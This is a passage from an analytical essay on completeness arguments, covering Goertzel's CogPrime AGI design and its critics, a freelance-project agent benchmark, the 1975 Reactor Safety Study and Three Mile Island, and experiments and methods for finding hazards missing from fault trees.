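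In the month that GPT-5 received an AGI score of 57%, the best agent on the index succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 that the model had reached 41.3% at a high effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%, even though Astra had solved almost all of the ARC puzzles.

The numbers may be so far apart because errors compound over many steps. Suppose a project takes 20 steps, all of which have to go right, and the agent gets each one right 83% of the time, independently of the others. It will finish only about 2.4% of projects successfully. At 95% per step, it will finish 36%. Real projects are messier, since agents can notice and repair mistakes, but an ability that looks quite good on its own can still be too unreliable for a long job. For the same reason, success on whole projects can rise very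 quickly once the separate abilities are nearly good enough.

None of this refutes the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues say they don't measure economically valuable know-how or predict automation, and an educated adult picked at random would also fail at most professional freelance projects. But anyone who argues from a faculty list to "this system can do the work" needs the combination premise, which the index tests fairly directly. An agent has to read the brief, plan, use its tools and notice its own errors within the same project, and it gets no credit for doing only most of these well.

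The index is incomplete too, because it covers only freelance projects that can be done remotely, which leaves out nursing, management and most other work. It is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. If an agent's work is bad, the grade doesn't show whether the agent misread the brief, forgot part of it or failed to check the result. A list of faculties is still better for finding the cause.

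## CogPrime, a design argued to be sufficient for human-level AI

CogPrime is a design for a thinking machine by Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who helped bring the term AGI into use. Newell's criteria and the AGI score grade existing theories and systems, but Goertzel had the more ambitious aim of arguing in advance that a machine would reach human-level intelligence if a team finished building it. *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) gives an overview of the design, and a book of more than 1,000 pages, *Engineering General Intelligence*, followed in 2014.

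The overview concludes that a completed CogPrime system, given a modest amount of experience in a reasonably rich world, will develop human-level general intelligence. Goertzel thought this would require no scientific breakthrough, only a moderate-sized team to spend some years completing the software and then raise and educate the resulting system. He didn't claim to have proved this conclusion. He wrote that mathematics could not yet predict how such a complex system would behave, and that his group had not built and tested enough of CogPrime to have convincing evidence.

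### A mechanism for each kind of memory

CogPrime has six kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning and thinking.

| Kind of memory | What it holds | Mechanism | What the mechanism does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative | Facts and beliefs | Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) | Draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain premises |
| Procedural | How to do things | MOSES, plus a simpler search for easy cases | Breeds and tests small programs until one does the job |
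| Episodic | Past and imagined events | A simulation engine | Replays events in an internal 3D world |
| Sensory | Sights, sounds and movements | A layered neural network, such as DeSTIN | Finds patterns in raw sensory data |
| Attentional | What matters at the moment | ECAN | Spreads an artificial currency among items, so that the richest get the most processing |
| Intentional | Goals | PLN and ECAN together | Breaks goals into subgoals and divides attention among them |

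Most of this knowledge goes into one shared store, the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links. Each node or link has a probability, a measure of how much evidence supports it, and separate values for its short-term and long-term importance.

Goal-directed behavior in CogPrime depends on rules of the form "in this context, this procedure will achieve this goal", and the system uses different mechanisms to find different missing parts. Suppose a virtual dog wants to please its owner, who has just said "fetch" with a ball nearby. The context and the goal are known, so MOSES searches for a procedure. If the dog wants food and begging has worked before, PLN looks for a context where begging is likely to work again, probably one with a friendly person.

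Four of the six kinds come from cognitive neuroscience, and Goertzel added the attentional and intentional ones. He argued that these kinds of knowledge differ so much that handling them all in one way would be far too inefficient. This argument supports having several kinds of memory, but it doesn't show that six are enough.

### The fourteen claims

Goertzel then set out 14 key claims and said that a reader who accepts them "should probably accept" that the approach is viable. In shortened form:

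1. A system can achieve general intelligence by using perception and memory to predict which actions will achieve its goals.
2. It needs to handle the six kinds of memory in specialized ways that work together.
3. The processes attached to different kinds of memory must be able to help one another past bottlenecks.
4. Memory must be both local, with an item in one place, and global, with the item spread across the network.
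5. Human-like intelligence needs senses and movements roughly like ours.
6. A path resembling human childhood is one sensible way to get there.
7. Teaching works best as a mix of free exploration, instruction, imitation, reward and correction.
8. One effective way to teach language is to build in some language tools and let the system revise them.
9. A system with adequate mechanisms for these kinds of memory, and an ability to spot large-scale patterns in itself, should develop complex internal structures, including a model of itself, in a suitable environment.
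10. The particular technical choices, such as PLN, MOSES and ECAN, are good ones for current computers.
11. The system needs to store the large-scale patterns it finds in itself as new knowledge.
12. Every algorithm in it should favor simple solutions.
13. With sensible ethical goals, it should behave more ethically than any human.
14. Once advanced enough, it should be able to improve itself radically.

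A reader who is 90% confident in each of the 14 claims, and treats them as independent, should give only a 23% chance that all of them are true. A stricter count gives 22 claims, because claim 10 bundles nine technical choices. A more generous count drops claims 13 and 14, which concern what the system might do after reaching human level.

| Confidence in each claim | 12 claims | 14 claims | 22 claims |
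|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the probabilities probably gives too low a figure, because the claims are not independent. Claims 2, 3 and 9 all assume that a mind works through several kinds of memory, so anyone who accepts one of them has more reason to accept the others. If the 14 claims were either all true or all false, 90% confidence in each would mean 90% confidence in the whole set. The right figure is presumably between 23% and 90%.

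The design also doesn't need every claim to be true. Claims 6 and 8 each describe one workable approach among others, and Goertzel calls human-like senses a great convenience rather than a necessity. If MOSES turned out to be a poor way to learn programs, the team could replace it. Goertzel says that not all of his ideas have to be correct for the project to succeed.

But the argument would have a gap even if we were confident in every claim. Most of the claims are that something is important or that some method is good, which doesn't show that the parts together are sufficient. Many early airplanes had wings, an engine and a light frame, all of which are important, and still crashed. The main exception is Claim 9, which is about what should happen once the mechanisms are in place, so the argument depends mostly on it. However, it applies only if the mechanisms are "adequate", and it is hard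 to see how anyone could know that before the system worked.

### Preschool tasks and a car-man

Goertzel drew up a list of mental faculties to measure progress. Its 14 entries, which are unrelated to the 14 claims, are perception, actuation (moving and using tools), memory, learning, reasoning, planning, attention, motivation, emotion, modeling self and other, social interaction, communication, quantitative skills, and building or creation. These divide into 57 narrower abilities, with example tasks for a robot in a preschool. In one task, Ben moves a ball to another box while Cassio is out of the room, and the robot has to predict where Cassio will look for it.

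A system that did well in half of the areas would represent "very substantial progress", and one that did well in 90% of them could be described as "almost there". With 14 areas, 90% means 13, so a system could reach this threshold without being able to learn, which is also a weakness of the plain average in the AGI score. Goertzel says the list is neither precise nor exhaustive and invites additions, which is reasonable for a research plan. But if the list may be incomplete, nobody can tell from a high score how far away the goal is.

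The tasks are also at a child's level, such as adding numbers under 10. Goertzel accepts that getting from a child-level system to an adult-level one would take much more work, but thinks the child-level system would already have all the basic components and interactions. This claim is a second completeness premise, and the overview supports it mainly by analogy with how people grow up.

The overview ends with a thought experiment. A teacher asks a CogPrime robot to use blocks to build something the teacher hasn't seen before. After a few false starts, the robot builds something and asks whether the teacher likes it. The teacher finds it beautiful and asks what it is. The robot answers that it is a "car man", with four wheels and a chassis but also a torso, arms and a head.

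In Goertzel's account of what would happen inside the system, nearly every component has a role. ECAN directs currency to the goal of pleasing the teacher. The simulation engine tries out structures before the robot touches a block. Concept blending combines "car" with "man". MOSES learns a procedure for making an arm, and PLN infers that a tall, thin structure may fall over.

A story like this can show that a design is coherent. If no component could plausibly have come up with the car-man, the story would have revealed a gap, and writing it may well have helped the team find some. But it can't show that a component will do its part, or do it in a reasonable time, because the author decides that it does. Goertzel's group also picked a task that involves essentially every process in the design. Such a task illustrates the design well but is a weak test of it, since a task chosen to use all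 the existing parts is unlikely to reveal a missing one. A task picked by a critic would be more informative.

### Labels and faculties

Drew McDermott, an American AI researcher, had warned about this kind of reasoning in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers often gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then credited the programs with what the names meant. McDermott suggested renaming the main loop of an understanding program "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it understood anything. He thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous early program by Newell and others, had caused needless excitement.

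The warning applies more to CogPrime's Atomspace than to PLN and MOSES, which are real algorithms with defined behavior and names that imply little. One example in the overview links a node for Ben Goertzel to a node for "incompetent" in the context of a node for "golf". A reader understands the joke from the labels, but replacing them with N1, N2 and N3 makes it clear that the system knows about golf only what its other links supply. In the block story, the robot "experiences the emotion of happiness" when the teacher praises it, and nearly all of the meaning there comes from the label.

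Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, objected to dividing intelligence into faculties at all. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that human-level intelligence was too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to divide it into the right pieces, and that even if researchers knew the pieces, they wouldn't know the right interfaces between them. This amounts to doubting both the completeness premise and the combination premise.

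Brooks built robots in layers that each produced a whole behavior. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places it could see. Each layer connected sensing directly to movement, and Brooks tested it in the real world before adding another. Like CogPrime, his robots never came close to human-level intelligence, so they don't show that his way of dividing the problem was right. But he could find out early when something didn't work. Goertzel wrote that CogPrime is hard to test meaningfully until nearly all of it is built and working together, so a disappointing result along the way can always be blamed on the parts still missing.

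### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel recognized that a list of parts is not enough to make a mind. He thought AI had not yet produced general intelligence because researchers had not combined the parts in the right way. He called what was missing "cognitive synergy", in which components help one another when they get stuck.

In one of Goertzel's examples, a robot at a preschool has to judge whether a new playmate, Bob, will become a regular visitor. PLN can't reach a confident conclusion from the inferences available to it, so it gives MOSES a list of past visitors who became regulars and a list of those who didn't. MOSES then searches for a program that distinguishes the two groups. Suppose it finds that older men in ties tend not to come back. The rule doesn't quite cover Bob, an older man in a tuxedo, but PLN can infer that he probably won't become a regular because a tuxedo is similar formal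 clothing.

Goertzel says that without help from one another, CogPrime's memory mechanisms will succumb to combinatorial explosions. If PLN had ten options at every step, for example, a chain of ten steps could go ten billion ways. If hints from other components cut the options to two, about a thousand ways would remain. In CogPrime, then, the item premise depends on the combination premise, because the memory mechanisms do their jobs only if the combination works.

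In 2012 the case for synergy was qualitative, and Goertzel had observed it only in simple situations. Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tried to make it precise. A process is stuck if it can't see any step that it is confident would bring the system much closer to its goals. To measure this, take a possible future pattern P in the system and multiply four numbers between 0 and 1:

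- g, how far P goes along with achieving the system's goals
- c, the confidence in that estimate
- e, the estimated probability that the process can bring P about
- d, the confidence in that second estimate

The degree to which the process is stuck is then

stuck = 1 − max(g × c × e × d)

where the maximum is over all patterns P. If the best available pattern has g = 0.8, c = 0.9, e = 0.7 and d = 0.9, the product is about 0.45, so the process is stuck to degree 0.55.

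Under this definition, two processes have synergy if in many situations exactly one of them is stuck. The synergy index is a weighted average of how often this happens at different degrees of being stuck.

This improves on the 2012 account because someone could in principle calculate it for a working system. But it measures whether two processes fail at different times, not whether they help each other. A chess program and a speech recognizer in the same robot would score well because one is usually stuck when the other isn't, even though neither can help the other.

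A separate conjecture concerns how processes help each other. If processes A and B have synergy, it will often take much less computing to translate A's problem into B's terms, let B solve it and translate the answer back than to let A continue alone. For example, if PLN needs 1,000 units of computing to get from "Bob is nice" to "Bob is helpful", but translation takes 50 units each way and MOSES needs 200, the detour takes 300. Researchers could test this by measuring the computing each route uses, or by cutting the connections between components and seeing how much performance falls.

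Goertzel's paper proposes three conjectures and proves none of them. The one about resource use includes words like "likely" and "often", so a few failures wouldn't refute it. He calls his application of the theory to his own design "hand-wavy" and describes it as an early step. At the time, OpenCog, the software for building CogPrime, did not systematically control its processes in the way the model assumes. The field has not gone much further. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) says there is still no formal framework for comparing AGI architectures or deriving guarantees about them.

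### Abilities without modules

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own ideas about thinking into their systems. This helps at first, but general methods that make better use of growing computing power then overtake those systems. He singled out two such methods, search and learning, and drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

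CogPrime only partly fits Sutton's criticism. MOSES is a search method, much of the design is about learning, and Goertzel has said he found the idea of typing in all human knowledge absurd. But he did build in rule-based language tools and a division of the mind into six kinds of memory. In 2013, the tool that turned the system's internal representations into English worked only for simple sentences. Language models later learned to write fluently by training on text, without grammar rules from their developers.

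They gained many of the other listed abilities in the same way. Developers train one large network on text, images and tasks, without a separate module for arithmetic, planning or modeling other minds. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that scores rose in 2025 in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics. The puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 require a system to explore, infer the goal, model how the environment works and plan. CogPrime would use several mechanisms to do this. In November 2026 ARC Prize listed scores between 97.7% and 100% on these puzzles for the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

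The success of general training is strong evidence against one of Goertzel's supporting arguments, that decades of practice showed a single memory structure for everything could not be effective. It is weaker evidence about CogPrime itself, because it shows only that several things on the list of claims were less important than they seemed, not that CogPrime would have failed.

General training doesn't produce every ability at once, either. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness around a model can also matter a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Developers now routinely give models tools and external memory, but they are adding these parts to a system that already has broad abilities, whereas Goertzel expected the breadth to emerge from the parts.

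### OpenCog and Hyperon

No one has completed CogPrime, so the claim that it would suffice remains untested. Goertzel estimated that refining, implementing and testing such a design would take at least dozens of person-years of expert work.

Partial versions have produced modest results. In 2007 and 2008 his group used a variant of OpenCog to control virtual dogs that learned tricks by imitation and reward and answered simple questions. He said their intelligence was not closely comparable to that of real dogs. In 2009 and 2010 the group connected OpenCog to a small humanoid robot, the Nao, in what he called an extremely simplistic way. Companies used parts of the software for language processing and for analyzing biological and financial data, so some components were useful on their own.

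In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) described a successor to OpenCog that they were building almost from scratch. OpenCog had been hard to scale up and use. When two developers connected it to a modern neural network library, the combination was inefficient because OpenCog ran so much more slowly than the library. This was a mundane failure in combining components, and no one would have predicted it from a diagram of the mind's faculties. Hyperon has a redesigned Atomspace and its own programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are part of the Atomspace and can rewrite it.

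Goertzel and colleagues also predicted that human-level AGI would "defy achievement" by simple architectures such as the language models of the time, or anything centered on them. That prediction looks much less safe now than in 2023. A promotional article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, says that by 2025 Hyperon was supporting pilot projects in games, bioinformatics, mathematical tools and social robots, but pilots in four fields are weak evidence of general intelligence. No published result seems to show that a Hyperon system had come close to human-level ability by late 2026.

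### A proof from requirements

Daniel Olsher's *Proof of Achievement of the First Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2024) gives the argument in its simplest form. Olsher, founder of the company Integral Mind, derives a set of requirements for AGI, says that the company's system meets them, and concludes that AGI has been achieved. The requirements include simulating the consequences of actions, understanding cause and effect, adapting to any context, and being provably safe and unbiased.

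Olsher says the proof can be attacked only by showing that the requirements are wrong or that the system doesn't meet them. These objections correspond to the completeness premise and the item premise. The combination premise is missing, so the proof would also fail if the system met each requirement separately but not all of them on the same task.

The requirements are doubtful too, because they imply that people don't have general intelligence. Olsher says they follow logically from what intelligence is and "cannot be other than they are". They include that a true AGI must be free of bias and able to understand everything accurately. But Olsher also writes that humans have more than 200 kinds of bias that nothing can correct, and that reality is too complex for them to comprehend.

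## The Reactor Safety Study and the accidents it could not list

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) started from a list of hazards rather than a list of faculties. It listed ways a nuclear power plant could fail and gave each a probability. About 50 commercial plants were running in the United States, and none had yet had an accident that released much radioactivity, so the risk had to be calculated rather than estimated from the number of past accidents.

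The government gave the job to Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate and combine the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures. The work took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. This kind of calculation is called probabilistic risk assessment, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now describes the study, also known by its report number WASH-1400, as the first full-scope use of the method.

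Rasmussen's team estimated that a given reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years. With 100 reactors running, the chance of a melt somewhere in the country would be about one in 200 each year. Most melts would probably kill nobody. An accident that killed at least 1,000 people would happen about once in a million years among the 100 plants. The team compared this risk to the chance of a meteorite killing as many.

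### Event trees and fault trees

A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split uranium atoms keep decaying. If the plant can't remove this heat, the fuel melts. The team therefore used two kinds of diagram to look for ways cooling could fail.

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could happen next. It splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. Every path through the tree is a possible accident, and its frequency is the frequency of the first failure multiplied by the probability of each branch along the way.

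This requires a failure probability for each safety system, but few whole systems had ever failed. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a system to the failures of its parts, for which there are better records. Two kinds of junction, called gates, connect these failures. At an AND gate, all the inputs have to fail for the output to fail, so analysts multiply their probabilities if the failures are independent. At an OR gate, one failure is enough, so they add the probabilities, which is approximately correct when the probabilities are small.

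Suppose a large pipe in some reactor breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both draw water through one valve. Each pump fails to start one time in 100, and the valve sticks two times in 10,000. The fault tree gives:

- both pumps fail (AND): 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- emergency cooling fails (OR): 0.0001 + 0.0002 = 0.0003

If the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, fails in one melt out of ten, the event tree has three paths.

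| Emergency cooling | Containment | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.0009997 |
| Fails | Holds | 0.00000027 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.00000003 |

The core melts about once in 3.3 million years. The tree is useful even if nobody trusts that figure, because it shows that the valve contributes twice as much risk as the two pumps together. A second valve would therefore help more than a third pump.

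### The branch that nobody drew

Now suppose both pumps get their power from one electrical panel, which fails one time in 1,000, and the analysts overlooked it. The true failure probability of the cooling system is 0.0013, more than four times the calculated one. Analysts can give a poorly known failure rate a wide margin of error, but that margin doesn't account for a branch they left out.

Leaving out a starting event can make the estimate even less accurate. If the plant loses its outside power supply once in ten years, and cooling then fails one time in 10,000, the core melts from this cause once in 100,000 years. That is 33 times as often as from all the accidents in the original tree combined.

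Leaving out failures always makes the total too low, but analysts can also overlook ways of saving the plant, such as an operator improvising with a spare pump, which makes the total too high.

The summary of the *Reactor Safety Study* concedes that there is "no way of proving" that Rasmussen's team considered every accident, but calls it unlikely that the team missed one that would change the overall risk significantly. The team had identified every significant source of radioactivity at a plant, knew that a large release required melted fuel, and knew what could physically cause fuel to melt.

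This argument from physics is stronger than the usual argument that qualified people followed a sound process. Fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the plant removes, so a list with the two headings "too much heat" and "too little cooling" is complete. But analysts can't derive every way to lose a cooling pump from that fact, so what they list under the headings may still be incomplete.

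### The Lewis review

In 1977 the commission asked seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and recommended that the commission use it more. The reviewers thought it was "conceptually impossible" for such trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. They cared whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that the trees left out only small contributions to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

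The group could not agree on whether Rasmussen's team had met this standard. Some members noted that nobody had found a new accident sequence of that size since 1975, and that several hundred reactor-years of operation had produced few signs of one. They concluded that unlisted accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Others had a nagging feeling that such a sequence would still be found. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to such a complex system well enough to show that core melts were much rarer than operating experience alone could establish.

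Von Hippel's caution seems right, because the operating record was too short to confirm the study's estimate. If core melts had been ten times as frequent as the study estimated, or one in 2,000 reactor-years, there would still have been an 86% chance of seeing none in 300 reactor-years.

Rasmussen's team had said its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five either way. Lewis and colleagues were certain this range was too narrow, though they couldn't say by how much or whether the central estimate was too high or too low. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

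The most striking example from Lewis and colleagues concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction when inserted into the core. The study team needed the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so three independent rods would all fail once in a trillion. If one failure in 100 has a cause that disables the other rods too, all three fail once in a million. The team had no good way to choose between these figures and took their geometric mean, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have been about one in two million, 500 times higher. The team knew that rods could fail together but had very little idea how often they would.

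The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of the criticisms also reported that the study's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded cogent comments, and that reviewers struggled to follow its unclear text. Both problems weaken the case for completeness, because outside readers are among the people most likely to notice a missing branch.

The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study's results were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. It is hard to see how any calculation could set such a limit on the risk from accidents that nobody had thought of.

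### Three Mile Island

Six months after the Lewis review, on March 28, 1979, about half the core melted in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators had stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed, and operators took eight minutes to notice. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. A control room light indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it had closed.

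Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The emergency cooling started automatically, as it should have. But a gauge reading led the operators to believe that the system had too much water rather than too little, so they turned the emergency cooling down.

| What happened | Treatment in the 1975 study |
|---|---|
| The normal water supply stopped | Included: interruptions of this kind were one of two main routes to a melt |
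| Backup valves were closed | Included as a type: the fault trees counted maintenance errors |
| A relief valve stuck open and caused a small leak | Included: the team found that small leaks contributed a lot to the risk |
| Operators misread the situation and reduced emergency cooling | Largely missing: the team counted operator errors, but not a crew that misunderstood the accident and switched off working equipment |
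| The containment held | The team expected it to fail eventually after a full melt, but here cooling returned in time |

The study was thus better than its reputation might suggest. It included most of the links in the chain, but it largely lacked a reason for well-meaning people to disable a system that worked. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, blame poor training and control room design for the operators' repeated misdiagnoses. Such errors are hard to put in a fault tree because they depend on what people believe at the time, and a single false belief can defeat several systems at once.

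Lewis and colleagues had also complained that the commission's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect the study's finding that interruptions, small leaks and human error were important contributors to risk.

The accident is also evidence about the estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance of at least one melt, or about 10% at the upper end of the team's stated range. One accident isn't enough to establish the true rate, and Three Mile Island was a different design from the two plants the team had studied in detail. Still, the accident fits better with the wider uncertainty the Lewis group had asked for.

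In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the problem in about 20 minutes. A year later, Lewis and colleagues wrote that any signs of unlisted accidents had so far "escaped recognition", with the possible exception of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The Davis-Besse incident was arguably one of those unrecognized signs.

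The commission later searched for such warnings systematically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 report that screened 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors of possible severe accidents, 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the 1975 Browns Ferry fire second. The fire damaged all five of the reactor's emergency core cooling systems because their cables ran close together. The operators saved the plant by improvising, so Lewis and colleagues used the fire as an example of both kinds of omission. They doubted that fires contributed as little to the risk as the study concluded, but thought the study gave too little credit to human ingenuity.

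### Reasons why a car won't start

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a fault tree has missing branches. Their tree listed reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh labeled "all other problems".

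Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three of the six branches without telling them. All participants read that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility. They then imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each category caused.

If people noticed what was missing, they would add the removed branches' share to "all other problems". The first group saw no branches for the starting system, ignition or mischief. Students who saw the full tree gave these branches 19.5%, 14.4% and 5.1%, and gave 7.8% to "all other problems". The first group should therefore have given "all other problems" 46.8%.

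| Participants with a pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students in the first group spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see. They attributed 43% of failures to the battery, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw pruned trees also judged starting failures less likely overall.

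The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and another 13 mechanics saw the full tree for comparison. The first group's estimate for "other" rose by 41% of the amount it should have, compared with 16% and 28% for the two student groups, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. With so few mechanics, the difference could easily be chance, and they still missed more than half of the gap.

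Slovic and colleagues attribute the effect to availability, the tendency to judge something likely if examples come easily to mind. A branch labeled "ignition system" makes people think of spark plugs, but they have no such prompt when the label is "all other problems". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others: ambiguity about which category a cause belongs to, and trust that whoever drew the tree included the important causes. They found evidence for availability and ambiguity, but none for trust.

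*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) proposes a simpler explanation, that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. The starting share is about 14% with seven categories and 25% with four, no matter how much "other" includes. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, although leading experts in decision analysis also showed it. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated earlier experiments on this tendency with 603 people. Most of the results replicated, but they were weaker than the originals, and the questions were about things like next week's weather, not fault trees.

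If Fox and Clemen are right, the figures in the "should have been" column are also suspect. They come from people who saw the full tree and who may have given mischief 5% partly because it had its own branch. The experiment shows that the same causes get a larger share when they are listed, but not which share is correct, since nobody counted real breakdowns.

Asking people to think of more causes may backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000), people who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people asked for fewer. Thinking of many reasons felt difficult, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few were left. People who knew the subject well relied more on the reasons they had recalled and were less biased, though they still didn't adjust enough.

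This suggests that a safety team shouldn't estimate unlisted risk by looking at its finished list and asking how much is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby's practice of deliberately scoring the "something missing here" claim harshly therefore seems sensible. A better estimate would need evidence from outside the list, such as the number of hazards a second search finds.

### Counting the hazards that analysts find

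Engineers have developed several methods to make such searches systematic. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow, temperature or pressure. "Reverse flow", for example, prompts the team to ask what would happen if liquid ran backwards through a pipe. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team instead goes through the components and asks how each could fail and what would follow.

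Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Validity of Prospective Hazard Analysis Methods*, compared a health care version of FMEA with a structured "what if" technique, a quicker relative of HAZOP, at a clinic for patients taking blood thinners. The FMEA workshop found 72 risks and the "what if" workshop found 61, but each missed more than half of what the other found. Neither list overlapped much with the problems that staff interviews and investigations of past incidents had revealed.

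Biologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose the two workshops had 30 risks in common, about the most that the result allows. FMEA then found 30 of the 61 risks on the other list, or roughly half. If it also found half of all the risks, the total would be about 146. The two workshops together found 103, so they would have missed about 43.

This gives a rough, nonzero estimate of the number of unlisted risks. The true number could be higher, because both workshops will tend to find the same obvious hazards, or lower, if they sometimes described the same risk in different words.

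System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, looks for hazards in a different place. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls the system. The diagram shows each controller, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

1. the controller doesn't take it when it is needed
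2. the controller takes it when it causes a hazard
3. it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
4. it stops too soon or goes on too long

The analysts then ask why each might happen, including cases in which every component works but a controller has a false picture of the system. At Three Mile Island, the operators could reduce emergency cooling. The second question on the list is when this would be dangerous, which is when the reactor is losing water. Asking why an operator might do it anyway leads to the misleading gauge. This is easy to say in hindsight, but STPA at least includes a question that points to the part of the accident that the 1975 study largely missed.

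The four questions cover nearly all the ways an action can go wrong, so the completeness premise depends mostly on the diagram. A diagram with 15 control actions generates 60 prompts, but if the analysts leave a maintenance contractor who can close valves out of it, they get no prompts about the contractor's actions.

Leveson and Thomas write in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in comparisons with fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and other methods, STPA found everything the others found and many more scenarios, especially ones involving software. They add that in some cases a real accident had happened that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. Independent results are less one-sided. In a controlled experiment with students, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) found that STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements than FMEA and fault trees but took beginners longer.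 Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, applied both methods to a car's collision avoidance system and got similar results.

The raw counts in these comparisons are weak evidence, because an analyst can turn one hazard into five by describing it in more detail, and a method's inventors are usually better at using it than at using its rivals. The tests with a hidden accident are more convincing, because they have a right answer that nobody chose to suit the method. But each test covers a single accident, so it can show that a method found something important but not how much the method missed. I trust most the finding that two competent searches of the same system produce rather different lists.

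### Barriers that work whatever the cause

Nuclear regulators respond to the completeness problem in two main ways. The first is to disclose what a calculation leaves out. NUREG-1855, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty, separates uncertainty about numbers and models from uncertainty about completeness, which it divides into known and unknown omissions. When analysts know they have left something out, such as fires or accidents during refueling, they can show that its risk is too small to matter, estimate an upper limit for it, or restrict the decision to what the analysis covers. No calculation can deal with omissions that nobody knows about.

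The second reply, meant for unknown omissions, is to build barriers that work regardless of how an accident starts and to keep safety margins larger than the known hazards require. Regulators call this defense in depth, and they expect plants to preserve it even when the calculated risk is low. The clearest example is the containment building, which kept in nearly all of the dangerous radioactivity at Three Mile Island, though its designers had not planned for a misleading gauge.

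Most safety work reduces the listed terms in the bound on total risk, but a good barrier also reduces u. If the containment holds in nine melts out of ten, it cuts the risk of a large release tenfold, whether or not the cause of the melt was listed. This works only if whatever melts the core doesn't also damage the containment or the equipment that protects it.

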